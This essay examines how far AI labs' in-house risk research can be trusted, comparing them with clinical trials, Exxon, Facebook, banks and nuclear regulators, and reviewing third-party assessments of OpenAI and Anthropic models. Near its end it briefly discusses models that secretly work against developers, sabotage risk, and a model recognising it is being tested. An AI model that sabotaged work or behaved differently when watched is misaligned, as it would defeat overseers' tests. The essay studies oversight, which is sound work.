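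Company employees who co-author clinical trials are in a somewhat similar position to in-house experts at AI labs. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 91.5% of those with at least one author from industry and 78.8% of those without. This difference doesn't prove that employees bias results, because companies may assign their own scientists to the drugs that look most promising.

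The effect of funding seems to depend a lot on the type of study. Barrios and colleagues combined reviews from medical journals and found only a small funding effect in randomised trials. In observational studies, in which researchers analyse what people do without assigning treatments, the odds of a significant result were 22.4 times as high with industry sponsorship. This figure is too extreme to apply to another field, but a larger effect in observational studies makes sense. A researcher with a large set of records can choose among many groups, periods and outcomes, while preregistering a trial removes most of those choices. Analyses of chatbot conversations are observational, so the funding effect could be larger there than in an uplift trial.

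An example from economics involves no shares or profits. Barrios and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Fabo and colleagues, which examined research on quantitative easing, the policy in which central banks buy bonds to stimulate the economy. Central bank economists reported larger effects on output and inflation than other researchers did. Central bankers know the subject unusually well, so some of them may have been right where academics were wrong. Still, the finding suggests that paying a lab's experts a fixed salary would not be enough to remove the problem. Staff may sincerely believe in their institution's work, and institutions tend to recruit people who do.

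Measuring a funding effect requires independent studies of the same question. Medicine has thousands of them, but many AI risks have only a handful, so nobody can yet calculate how much more reassuring the labs' findings are than everyone else's.

### Good research and misleading companies

Exxon's scientists investigated whether burning the company's products would heat the planet, and they largely got the answer right. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections*, searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists. They found 16 projections of global temperature from between 1977 and 2003 and compared them with later temperatures. Most came from models that Exxon's scientists built or ran, often with outside researchers.

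Depending on the measure, 63–83% of the projections were consistent with the warming that followed. Because a vague forecast can pass that test easily, Supran and colleagues also calculated how much better each projection did than a forecast of no warming. The company's projections scored 67–75% on average, about as good as those of independent models. Its scientists expected 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade and correctly predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000.

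Supran and colleagues say that ExxonMobil publicly exaggerated the uncertainties and disparaged climate models. The company has claimed that its critics accuse it falsely, which Supran disputes in PIK's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023). Supran and Oreskes disclose that they have both given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell oil company shares. These interests could bias their account of the company's motives more easily than their comparison of dated forecasts with temperature records, which anyone can repeat.

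Neither pressure on the scientists nor selection among them corrupted this research, and the scientists published some of their projections in journals. The problem was in the company's public statements. A lab that publishes sound research can therefore still issue unreliable press releases, and readers should check whether executives' claims match what the lab's experts have written. With AI, executives' claims can also be more dramatic than the experts' work, as when Jack Clark promoted the growth in Anthropic's extreme scenario without most of the assumptions behind it.

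Independent scientists could study the climate without Exxon's data, and they publicly reached the same conclusions as Exxon's own scientists. But if an AI lab misrepresented what its users' conversations showed, outsiders would have no equivalent record to consult.

Social media companies are more similar to AI labs in this way. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (now Meta), leaked many internal documents. On one slide, the company's researchers had written that Instagram, which Facebook owns, made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already reported such issues. It added that the survey had asked about 12 problems, and that for 11 of them, more of the girls who struggled with the problem said Instagram helped than said it made things worse.

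The reply corrected an important misreading, since one in three girls with a problem is far fewer than one in three girls. But both the slide and the reply relied on girls' own opinions of how Instagram affected them, which, without a comparison group, could not show whether it harmed them or was safe. Facebook had not stopped its researchers from doing honest work, since they had asked an awkward question and recorded the answer. But it had kept that work private, and outsiders could argue about the survey only because someone leaked it.

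### Banks that gave risk officers power

Banks provide evidence that employees can restrain their employer. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied the 74 largest listed companies that own American banks. They built an index of how strong and independent each company's risk management was, using hand-collected data on how it was organised. Companies that scored high in 2006, just before the financial crisis, had less exposure to severe losses in 2007 and 2008.

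A 2012 draft of Ellul and Yerramilli's 2013 study covers 1995 to 2010. Companies with strong risk management also had fewer bad loans during the crisis, and their profits and share prices held up better. Over the whole period, a higher risk management score in one year was associated with a lower risk of extreme losses later.

Cautious banks might be more likely to appoint powerful risk officers. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by comparing each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences in culture. They also accounted for size, profitability and how closely the chief executive's pay depended on performance. But a bank that became more cautious for another reason, such as a new chief executive, might have strengthened its risk management and cut its risks at the same time. The study is good evidence that strong internal controls work, though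 weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

The index reflects the standing of the people who manage risk, based on whether a company has a chief risk officer, how senior and well paid that officer is compared with other executives, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee is. Because Ellul and Yerramilli combined these features into one score, their main results can't show which mattered most. The results suggest that high pay need not compromise an expert. In a bank, it can indicate that the risk officer ranks high enough to argue with the people who want to take the risk. The amount of pay matters less than whether it depends on the product selling well.

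AI labs' specialists seem to have less power than such an officer. OpenAI's council on well-being could only advise, and California's SB 53 gives most economists and clinicians no channel to a lab's directors. Nothing public suggests that an economist at any lab can stop an executive from making a misleading claim about jobs.

Even a lab that copied the banks' arrangements might not get the same results, because a bank that lends recklessly can lose its own money. Its risk officer protects the shareholders, so her colleagues have a selfish reason to listen to her. If an AI model puts translators out of work, they bear most of the cost, and the lab may profit. The comparison is better for harms that can lead to lawsuits against the lab or to regulation. A clinician who warns that a chatbot is encouraging users' suicidal thoughts may protect the company as well as the users.

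### How much do readers discount a conflict of interest?

Barrios and colleagues ran a randomised survey to find out how much a conflict of interest reduces people's trust in research. They surveyed leading economists (18% responded) and a much larger group of other economists (8% responded). A polling company also questioned 1,500 people chosen to represent the American public.

Each participant rated how much they believed each of nine research findings, seven of them in economics. They then learned about the researchers' interests, which varied at random, and reported how their trust had changed. The table gives averages for the three groups together.

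| What participants learned | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| A company supplied the data and could review the paper before its release | −52% |
| The author received $1 million in consulting fees from an interested company | −44% |
| The author was seeking a seat on a company's board | −42% |
| The author received $10,000 in consulting fees | −37% |
| The data were private, and the result suited the industry | −27% |
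| The data were private, and the result did not suit the industry | −13% |
| The data were public | +4% |
| A company supplied the data but gave up its right to review the paper | +12% |

Making the fee 100 times as large reduced trust by only seven more percentage points. Barrios and colleagues conclude that people worry less about researchers selling their results than about motivated reasoning, the tendency to find arguments for what one would like to be true. If participants are right, capping an in-house expert's pay would achieve little.

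The size of the drop also depends on what people expected beforehand. Disclosure reduced trust by 28% on average, say from 100 to 72. But participants probably gave their first rating knowing that some research is conflicted. Barrios and colleagues estimated that 39% of papers in a leading economics journal had a possible conflict. If participants had that figure in mind, 100 was an average of conflicted papers at 72 and unconflicted ones at some higher value c:

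0.39 × 72 + 0.61 × c = 100.

This makes c about 118, and 72 is 39% below that. Barrios and colleagues therefore estimate that a conflicted paper is worth 39% less to readers than the same paper without a conflict. The reduction is 58% for a paper whose data provider kept the right to review it.

The percentages are less exact than they look, because participants chose phrases such as "somewhat" or "seriously", which the researchers chose to count as changes of 20% and 50%. That choice affects the size of each drop more than the ranking of conflicts. Economists who care about conflicts of interest may also have been more likely to answer, although the survey company's participants did not know the subject when they accepted the invitation.

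None of the economics examples had an author who worked for the interested company. An in-house economist at an AI lab usually has several of the conflicts in the table, including private data, company review before release and pay from an interested party. The percentages can't be added, since the total would soon exceed 100%, but each conflict makes the others more worrying. A discount of around half seems a reasonable guess at how readers would treat a lab's reassuring study if they considered who wrote it.

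Readers may not think about a researcher's conflicts of interest. Barrios and colleagues found no significant difference in how often other researchers cited papers with and without conflicts in two economics journals. That could mean the editors had kept out the biased work, or that readers seldom look at disclosures unless a survey shows them one. Readers are even less likely to look when they see a headline about a lab's research.

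The survey measured trust, which can be mistaken. A reader who automatically halves the weight of everything a lab publishes will undervalue its best work, such as Massenkoff and McCrory's finding on young workers. Respondents discounted results from private data about half as much when the results went against the industry, which is sensible if the industry would have preferred a different answer.

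The largest drop and the largest gain in the table both concern a company's right to review a paper, so a lab could probably earn some trust by giving up that right. For economists alone, the gain was about 20%. The offer would be less convincing from an employer than from a company that only supplied data, because an employer also decides on promotions. Outside assessors paid by a lab face a similar problem if they hope for another contract.

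Specialists were more forgiving of conflicts of interest in their own fields. When a paper about a trading strategy came from someone who had received $1 million in consulting fees, trust fell by 15% among financial economists and 36% among economists who study competition between firms. When a paper on supermarket mergers came from someone who had earned $400,000 testifying for a company in a merger case, trust fell by 39% among financial economists and 23% among those who study competition. Specialists' greater knowledge of their fields can't easily explain this, because they did not start out more suspicious of the findings. Barrios and colleagues think people are reluctant to believe that close colleagues are biased because they would then have to admit that they might be biased too. A labour economist may therefore be the best person to find a mistake in a lab's study of jobs, but still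 be too forgiving of conflicts of interest if a friend wrote it.

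## What do peer review and outside access to data add?

When a scientist submits a paper to a journal, the editor usually asks two or three specialists to look for mistakes. These reviewers can judge whether the researchers made a suitable comparison, chose the right statistics and drew conclusions that follow from the results. They can also ask for more work, as Marcus would have done with OpenAI's 2024 study of biological threats.

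Peer reviewers work from what the authors send them. They rarely get the raw data, and they don't know which other studies the authors ran but didn't publish. They also can't choose the research question. Someone reviewing a paper on how much time ChatGPT saves can find errors in the estimate, but can't demand a second paper on how many people lost their jobs.

Much of what AI labs publish about risk isn't even peer reviewed. Lab researchers submit technical papers to peer-reviewed journals and machine learning conferences, but the labs write and publish their own system cards. OpenAI also published its own estimates of how many users are in crisis, and most of the labs' economic research appears as company reports or working papers, sometimes after comments from outside economists.

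### How outsiders reviewed a claim that reactors were safe

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, whose job included promoting nuclear power, began an in-house study of reactor accidents. Its officials wanted to convince the public that such accidents were very unlikely, the historian Thomas Wellock writes in *The Reactor Safety Study*, an account published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC took over the older agency's regulatory work and published the accident study in October 1975. In its press release, the NRC put the chance that a reactor accident would kill someone living near a plant at one in five billion per year, according to Hendrie (1979), by then the NRC's chairman.

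No reactor of this kind had ever melted down, so the researchers could not count past meltdowns. Instead they broke possible accidents into chains of smaller failures and multiplied the probabilities. If a meltdown requires three safety systems to fail, and each independently has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of a meltdown is one in a million. But failures can share a cause. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fire that disables all three systems, the total is about

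0.01³ + 0.0001 = 0.000101,

which is roughly 100 times as high. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama showed that this was a real danger. The plant had violated rules for separating cables, which were meant to stop a single fire from disabling the backup systems. The operators improvised and saved the reactor.

Congressman Morris Udall complained about the study, especially its Executive Summary. In 1977 the NRC appointed seven outside experts to review the study, with the physicist Harold Lewis as chairman. They held a wide range of views on nuclear safety, and Lewis reported that the NRC's commissioners never tried to influence them.

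Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) spent a year reviewing the study. Their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* called the study honest and its method sound, and recommended that the NRC use the method more widely. One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could show with much confidence that meltdowns were far rarer than experience alone could establish. By the rule of three, 300 reactor-years without a meltdown would show only that the rate was probably below one per 100 reactor-years.

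Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. The study gave operators too little credit for improvising, which made the risk look larger, and probably did not deal adequately with failures that share a cause, which made it look smaller. But the reviewers were sure the study had greatly understated the uncertainty of its estimates. They blamed scarce data, the difficulty of quantifying shared causes and some incorrect statistics.

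The reviewers also checked particular claims, including the study's assurance to critics that if radioactive strontium leaked into a small river, its concentration would stay well below the legal limit for drinking water. They repeated the calculation with the study's own numbers. A leak of 100 curies a day into a river carrying about 32 billion litres a day gives roughly 3 billionths of a curie per litre, ten times the limit.

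Outsiders commented on a draft in 1974, but they had little time, and the report was nearly a foot thick with no index. Many of the people qualified to review it worked in the reactor industry, where Lewis and colleagues thought there were "surely some inhibitions". One company found 45 deficiencies in the draft and judged that 34 remained in the final version. Several critics asked the staff to label certain figures in the Executive Summary "early fatalities", because the figures left out people who would die later, for instance from cancer. The staff ignored the request, and the summary compared those early deaths with deaths from cars, hurricanes and other causes, in what Lewis and colleagues called a "generally soothing tone".

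In January 1979 the NRC accepted the criticisms. It withdrew any past endorsement of the Executive Summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. It also agreed that the original peer review had been inadequate. The NRC kept the method and allowed its staff to use parts of the study that had enough data behind them. Anyone who requested a copy would also get the Lewis report.

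The power industry's research institute, EPRI, defended the numbers. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study could have understated the risk by less than a factor of four, and had more likely overstated it. EPRI had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it may have been right. Lewis and colleagues never claimed that reactors were more dangerous than the study had estimated. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be correct but that there was no way to measure whether they were. The NRC had presented a very uncertain number to the public as if it were well established.

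Two months after the NRC's retraction, the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania had a serious accident. It involved a small loss of coolant and operator mistakes, both of which the Reactor Safety Study had identified as major contributors to the risk. The in-house experts had therefore done valuable work, and outside review separated it from the study's reassuring headline claim. But the review took more than three years from the study's publication, and a lab may replace an AI model several times in that time.

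### What the reviewers at *Science* could not see

Reviewers of the reactor study could at least repeat its calculations. When the evidence comes from a company's private systems, reviewers may not know what to check. In 2020 Meta let outside academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US election. Meta paid for the research, but the academics accepted no money for themselves. *Science* and *Nature* published the first four papers in July 2023, after peer review. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) claimed that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence".

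In one of the papers, Guess and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment that randomly assigned users to Facebook's normal news feed, which an algorithm sorts, or to a feed that showed the newest posts first. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithm's feed, which suggested that the algorithm protected people from misinformation.

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out that the algorithm in the experiment was not the normal one, because Meta made 63 emergency changes to the feed around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The paper on the experiment did not report these changes. Using other Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

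A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. During the experiment, the algorithm's feed had 59.1% as much untrustworthy content as the newest-first feed. If the emergency changes had cut the algorithm's figure by 24% throughout, the normal algorithm would have had

59.1% / 0.76 = 78%

as much, so the reduction would have been about 22% instead of 41%. The true correction may be smaller, because the experiment began almost six weeks before the election. Bagchi and colleagues also measured untrustworthy content differently from Guess and colleagues, and they don't claim that their 24% carries over exactly.

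The paper had a suitable comparison, a large sample and a preregistered plan, but its readers did not know that one side of the comparison had changed. The editor of *Science* decided that no correction was warranted but published an editorial alerting readers to the problem, according to a news report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Meta replied that it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions. An AI lab could cause the same problem by updating its chatbot halfway through an outside study of users' loneliness.

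### "Independence by permission"

The academics and Meta had invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, to observe their work. After watching more than 500 hours of meetings and conducting 41 interviews, he concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy but should not be a model for other collaborations, because the academics had "independence by permission". He explained his reasoning in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

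The academics controlled the analysis and the wording of the papers. But Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it did not let them invent new Facebook features and test whether these reduced polarisation. Only Meta's researchers could handle the raw data, though the academics could inspect the code.

The academics also had to know what to ask for. One team wanted data on who follows whom and understood that Meta had refused to provide it. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had withheld something or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

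Meta influenced the order of publication too. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, and they had told Wagner that they expected these to show the smallest effects. When the papers appeared, many headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for America's political divisions. As an innocent explanation for this order, Wagner notes that experiments are quicker to analyse than the project's other studies. A later experiment from the project, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, found that removing political adverts for six weeks also had no detectable effect on polarisation or turnout. This makes it less likely that the early papers were unrepresentative.

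Wagner also thought Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, claimed more than the papers showed, and *Science* objected too. The academics did at least persuade Meta not to release Clegg's statement before the papers.

### Outsiders study conversations with Claude

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design studies of its usage data, and it believes it was the first AI company to do so. The groups were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, the non-profit that Cunningham joined after leaving OpenAI. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes how the pilot worked.

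1. Each group wrote questions to ask about every conversation, such as what kind of guidance the user wanted. Anthropic's staff helped put the questions into a form that its analysis tool, Anthropic Insights, could use.
2. The groups tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations, where they could compare the tool's answers with the text.
3. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final questions.
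4. For each group, Claude read about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 and answered the questions. The tool sorted similar answers into clusters, and Claude wrote a description of each cluster.
5. Anthropic's staff read all the descriptions and removed or edited some of them. The groups received only the descriptions and totals, never a conversation.
6. The groups had about 60 days to analyse the results and send Anthropic a draft.

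The contracts let Anthropic review the work for users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. It had no other say over the findings, and the groups could publish results that embarrassed it. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how the drafts described its tool. It also released the data the groups had received, so other researchers can check the groups' analysis.

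The Stanford group found that in more than half of conversations, people delegated consequential tasks to Claude, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. In nearly three quarters of conversations, the user set the direction and Claude assisted.

The other two groups had only early results when Anthropic announced the pilot. Researchers at Oxford found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. Claude may have affected users' moods or responded to them.

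METR estimated how much time different versions of Claude saved on coding tasks. It compared how long the tasks took with Claude's guesses of how long they would have taken without AI. Newer versions seemed to save more time. METR also found that Claude's guesses correlated with developers' actual times in an earlier study. But a correlation would not reveal a constant bias. If Claude always guessed twice the true time, the correlation could be perfect and METR would still overestimate the time saved. The bias would distort comparisons between versions less, because it would affect all of them.

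### What Anthropic still controlled

Anthropic chose partners it already had relationships with and trusted to handle a pilot's problems. That is understandable for a first attempt, but a company that picks its own examiners can avoid those it expects to be most critical. Anthropic has since invited other researchers to express interest. If it expands the programme, it could let an outside body choose among them.

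| | Meta's election studies | Anthropic's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of outsiders | Mostly scholars already linked to a data-sharing project with Facebook | Groups that Anthropic already knew |
| Funding | Meta paid for the research, but not the academics | Anthropic paid to run its tool |
| Questions | The academics, within limits set by Meta | The outside groups, within the limits of the tool |
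| Access to raw data | Meta's researchers | No human researcher; Claude read the conversations |
| Company's grounds for objecting | Privacy and legal duties | Privacy, misuse, confidentiality and accuracy |
| Final wording of findings | The academics | The outside groups |

Anthropic also made the final decision on what data to share. The table shows how much Anthropic redacted or removed from the open-ended results its staff reviewed.

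| | Share of clusters | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic says it shared most evidence of misuse and withheld only descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. It gave the groups a reason for each change. The withheld results are too small a share to overturn a finding about half or three quarters of conversations, but they could matter for a rare harm. A harm that occurs in one conversation in 1,000 would appear in only 250 out of 250,000, and the withheld results could in principle include all of them.

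The tool also drops clusters with too few users or conversations and merges some small ones. Anthropic had researchers at Imperial College London try for two weeks to identify users from the results, and they failed. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, so Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially. This will protect privacy better but make rare harms even harder to find.

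The Oxford figures leave out one question because Anthropic removed all the results for it. Its staff strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions. They may well have been right, but the Oxford researchers had to rely on the company's judgement. Sending the results with a warning would have let the researchers decide for themselves.

The Oxford study used Claude itself to analyse conversations. Anthropic warns that Claude tends to put the worst interpretation on problems it describes, partly because its instructions encourage it to name harmful behaviour clearly. For example, it may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". An earlier check, which covered only topics, found that about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their cluster's description. Nobody had validated the tool for judging users' emotions or Claude's behaviour,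 which Oxford was studying. Anthropic therefore advises against using these clusters to measure how common a harm is.

*Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* raises a similar problem in social media research. It argues that when academics rely on a platform's own classifiers and categories, their results are harder for others to replicate, and that failing to disclose this reliance impedes peer review. Anthropic disclosed its tool's weaknesses in detail, but outsiders still can't check Claude's answers against the conversations.

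The pilot also excluded business plans and API customers, who automate more than chat users do, so a group testing the lab's claims about jobs would have lacked some of the most important records. None of the three groups set out to measure whether Claude had put people out of work, helped with weapons or harmed distressed users. The pilot is good evidence that a lab can let outsiders ask their own questions without exposing its users, but it adds little evidence about whether those risks are small.

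### Reviewers and editors with ties to industry

Independent review is hard to arrange if most specialists have worked with the industry. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had recently worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, received money from them, or written papers with their employees.

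Readers could identify a link to industry from the text of 20% of the papers, but the researchers found one for 49%. Of 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a link to industry.

Some of the editors and reviewers who evaluated the papers also had ties to industry. Of 80 academics who served as editors, 34% had at least one tie, and none of these ties appeared in the published papers. Most reviewers are anonymous, but of the 82 whose names the journals had published, about 30% had ties recent enough to require disclosure under the journals' rules. Some of those reviewers may have told the editor privately. From these figures, Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimated that about 80% of the papers had an author, editor or reviewer with a link to industry.

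A tie does not prove bias, since the definition includes having written a paper with a Microsoft employee a few years before reviewing a study of Facebook. Bak-Coleman and colleagues did not test whether papers with ties reached more favourable conclusions, but they found that ties were especially common in research on people who share misinformation and rare in research on how the platforms work. Companies may have steered researchers towards studying users, or supported researchers who already preferred to study them.

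The researchers' own study is a preprint, and they have not released the data because it would identify individuals, which makes the results harder for others to check. They also disclose some ties to companies, including Microsoft's support for a research centre to which two of them belong. On the other hand, they probably missed many of the editors' ties. When they compared editors' CVs with the public records, the records included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

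Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had industry ties, but those who published often in these journals nearly always did. An editor who wants an experienced reviewer is therefore likely to choose someone with ties. Similarly, reviewers of the reactor study often worked in the reactor industry. The same could happen with AI if labs hire or fund many of the people who understand their data. Bak-Coleman suggested that journals audit the social media research they have published and correct papers that broke their disclosure rules, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026). An audit would help editors find independent experts, though it would not create more of them.

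### Reviewing data that could help an attacker

Journals usually expect authors to share their data and code, which would be reckless for some research on biological weapons. In October 2025 *Science* published a paper led by Microsoft researchers on how companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. Some of the data and methods could have helped someone evade the screening, so the researchers gave them to a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), instead of posting them online.

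A researcher who wants the material applies to IBBIS, explains who they are and how they plan to use it, and signs an agreement if IBBIS approves. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is, so an applicant who needs only a summary doesn't receive the code. This arrangement, called managed access, lets qualified outsiders try to replicate a result without making the dangerous parts public.

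A lab could do the same with the participants' answers and the marking scheme from an uplift study. Other biologists could then check whether the markers had been too generous or too strict, which they could not do with the 2025 reports on weapons risk. The review would be independent only if the organisation holding the material decided, without asking the lab, who could see it, and if the lab deposited the complete results before it knew who would apply.

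## Do third-party assessors do better?

Journal reviewers judge the evidence a lab sends them, but a third-party assessor can test the model itself and sometimes read the lab's internal documents. Most assessors are small organisations. METR measures how much AI models can do without human help, SecureBio studies biological risks, and Apollo Research looks for models that secretly work against their developers. The British and US governments also have their own assessors, AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). All five need a lab's cooperation to study an unreleased model or a confidential document, so the terms of that cooperation largely determine what they can find out and tell the public.

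### What assessors agree to

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay every assessor, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. Payment never depends on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to find no problems, but an assessor may still hope that a favorable result will lead to another contract.

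Assessors also sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI has published excerpts from some of them. One excerpt allows an assessor to use its work in a non-commercial publication only after OpenAI has approved the text in writing. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause doesn't limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing. The clause also treats anything an assessor discovers by using an unreleased model as confidential. Under another excerpt, some of the confidentiality obligations expire after two years.

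OpenAI has approved detailed reports by METR, Apollo and the security company Irregular. But METR disclosed in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval. Lawyers can reasonably check a report for trade secrets, but communications staff look after the company's image, which gives them a reason to object to bad news.

Government assessors don't need a lab's money, and they sometimes get unusually deep access. OpenAI worked with CAISI in July 2025 to find security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on a user's behalf. According to LLMBase's summary of OpenAI's account, AISI received unreleased safeguards and models with some protections removed, and it reported more than a dozen weaknesses, which led to fixes.

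| Assessor | Type and funding | Example of access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit, funded by donations | Anthropic's unredacted risk reports | Anthropic could veto its reviews until the terms changed in October 2026 |
| SecureBio | Non-profit | A week with two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of the August 2026 risk report |
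| Apollo Research | Research organisation that also offers a monitoring product | Six people inside OpenAI for four months | Publishes two reports; OpenAI may request redactions |
| AISI | British government | OpenAI's unreleased safeguards | Publishes some of its research, such as the persuasion study |
| CAISI | US government | ChatGPT Agent | No duty to publish test results, as of September 2026 |

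OpenAI also asks specialists to test its models on problems from their own field. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, a panel of experts invented biological scenarios, used a version of the model that refuses no requests, and scored how much its guidance would help a novice or someone like themselves. These experts know far more biology than most AI evaluators. But they had to imagine what a novice would do with the answers, and the experts who forecast Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had badly misjudged this.

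### OpenAI's worst-case study

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Anyone can download and retrain such models, and the company can't withdraw them or stop people from removing their safeguards. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. They let it browse the web while training it on tasks related to creating biological threats, and they also trained it on hacking competitions. OpenAI concluded that even the retrained model stayed below "High", the capability level at which the company's safety policy requires stronger safeguards.

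Testing a retrained model comes closer to an upper bound on its dangerous abilities than an ordinary test does, but only if the retraining was good enough. OpenAI believed that few outsiders had the equipment and skill to repeat the retraining, so it asked them to criticise its methods instead. It gave METR and other reviewers an early draft, a description of the training data and transcripts from an older model that had gone through the same process. The reviewers could recommend only additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, and OpenAI had to be able to carry out the recommendations within 14 business days. The review did not cover whether to release the models.

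METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and called six urgent. One concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory instructions. In METR's reading, it was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's o3 had not exceeded the experts, so the claim that a model was below High might depend on it. METR asked for checks on the test and for training data that resembled it. OpenAI corrected a version of the test that had overestimated performance, reran every model, and added protocols with deliberate errors to the training data.

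OpenAI also more clearly described the attacker it had in mind, reported how some scores changed with more computation, and published results that helped distinguish a model's refusals from its inability to answer. METR counted five of the six urgent recommendations as implemented, and eight of all 17. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 in its model card. It gave reasons for those it did not adopt.

METR and OpenAI still disagreed about the remaining urgent request for clear criteria on when a model counts as High. OpenAI first replied that it made a holistic judgement. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had preregistered internal thresholds, but it would not share them, the reasoning behind them or the registration procedure. Reed and colleagues had found the same gap in OpenAI's report on o3.

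METR also had to delete a passage from its review that drew on an earlier draft of the paper, which OpenAI considered confidential. The passage compared that draft with the published version to show how OpenAI had responded to the request for criteria. METR disclosed the deletion in a footnote and says its conclusions did not change, but readers lost a comparison that could have helped them judge OpenAI's response.

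### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has gone further with Anthropic and reviewed the company's whole argument that a risk is low. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the company's models were very unlikely to take harmful actions on their own that would lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with a review by its own staff and one by METR, which agreed with the conclusion.

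METR's next review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic shared a draft on 11 February 2026, and METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points. Anthropic revised the report after receiving METR's criticisms, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR could also read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It thought that publishing them would do Anthropic some harm and tell the public little about the risk, although part of one passage could have been public.

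METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It remained unconvinced that Anthropic's tests would reliably detect bad behaviour, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. METR also saw little evidence that set an upper limit on what the model could do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff to set that limit.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research and development. Most of the company's automated tests had become too easy to show whether the model was close to automating this work. Anthropic therefore used the same survey to ask 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. At first, three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic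 contacted those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

METR (2026) found that this was inaccurate, because one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), an updated version that anticipated a correction by Anthropic, keeps several other objections:

- The most reassuring answer available was a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% counted as reassuring.
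- The survey's title and one of its headings hinted at the expected answer.
- Earlier experiments had made METR doubt that people can judge how AI affects their own work.
- Anthropic questioned only the employees who had given alarming answers.

The last objection matters even if nobody felt pressure to change their mind. Suppose a fifth of the 16 employees misunderstood the question, regardless of which answer they gave. Talking to the five who were alarmed would correct about one mistake, but about two mistakes among the other 11 would go undiscovered.

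METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish it, and would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. METR agreed because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that Opus 4.6 was automating any dangerous field of research. Anthropic did not have those months of experience when it decided to release the model, so a lab's conclusion can turn out to be right even if the lab had too little evidence for it at the time.

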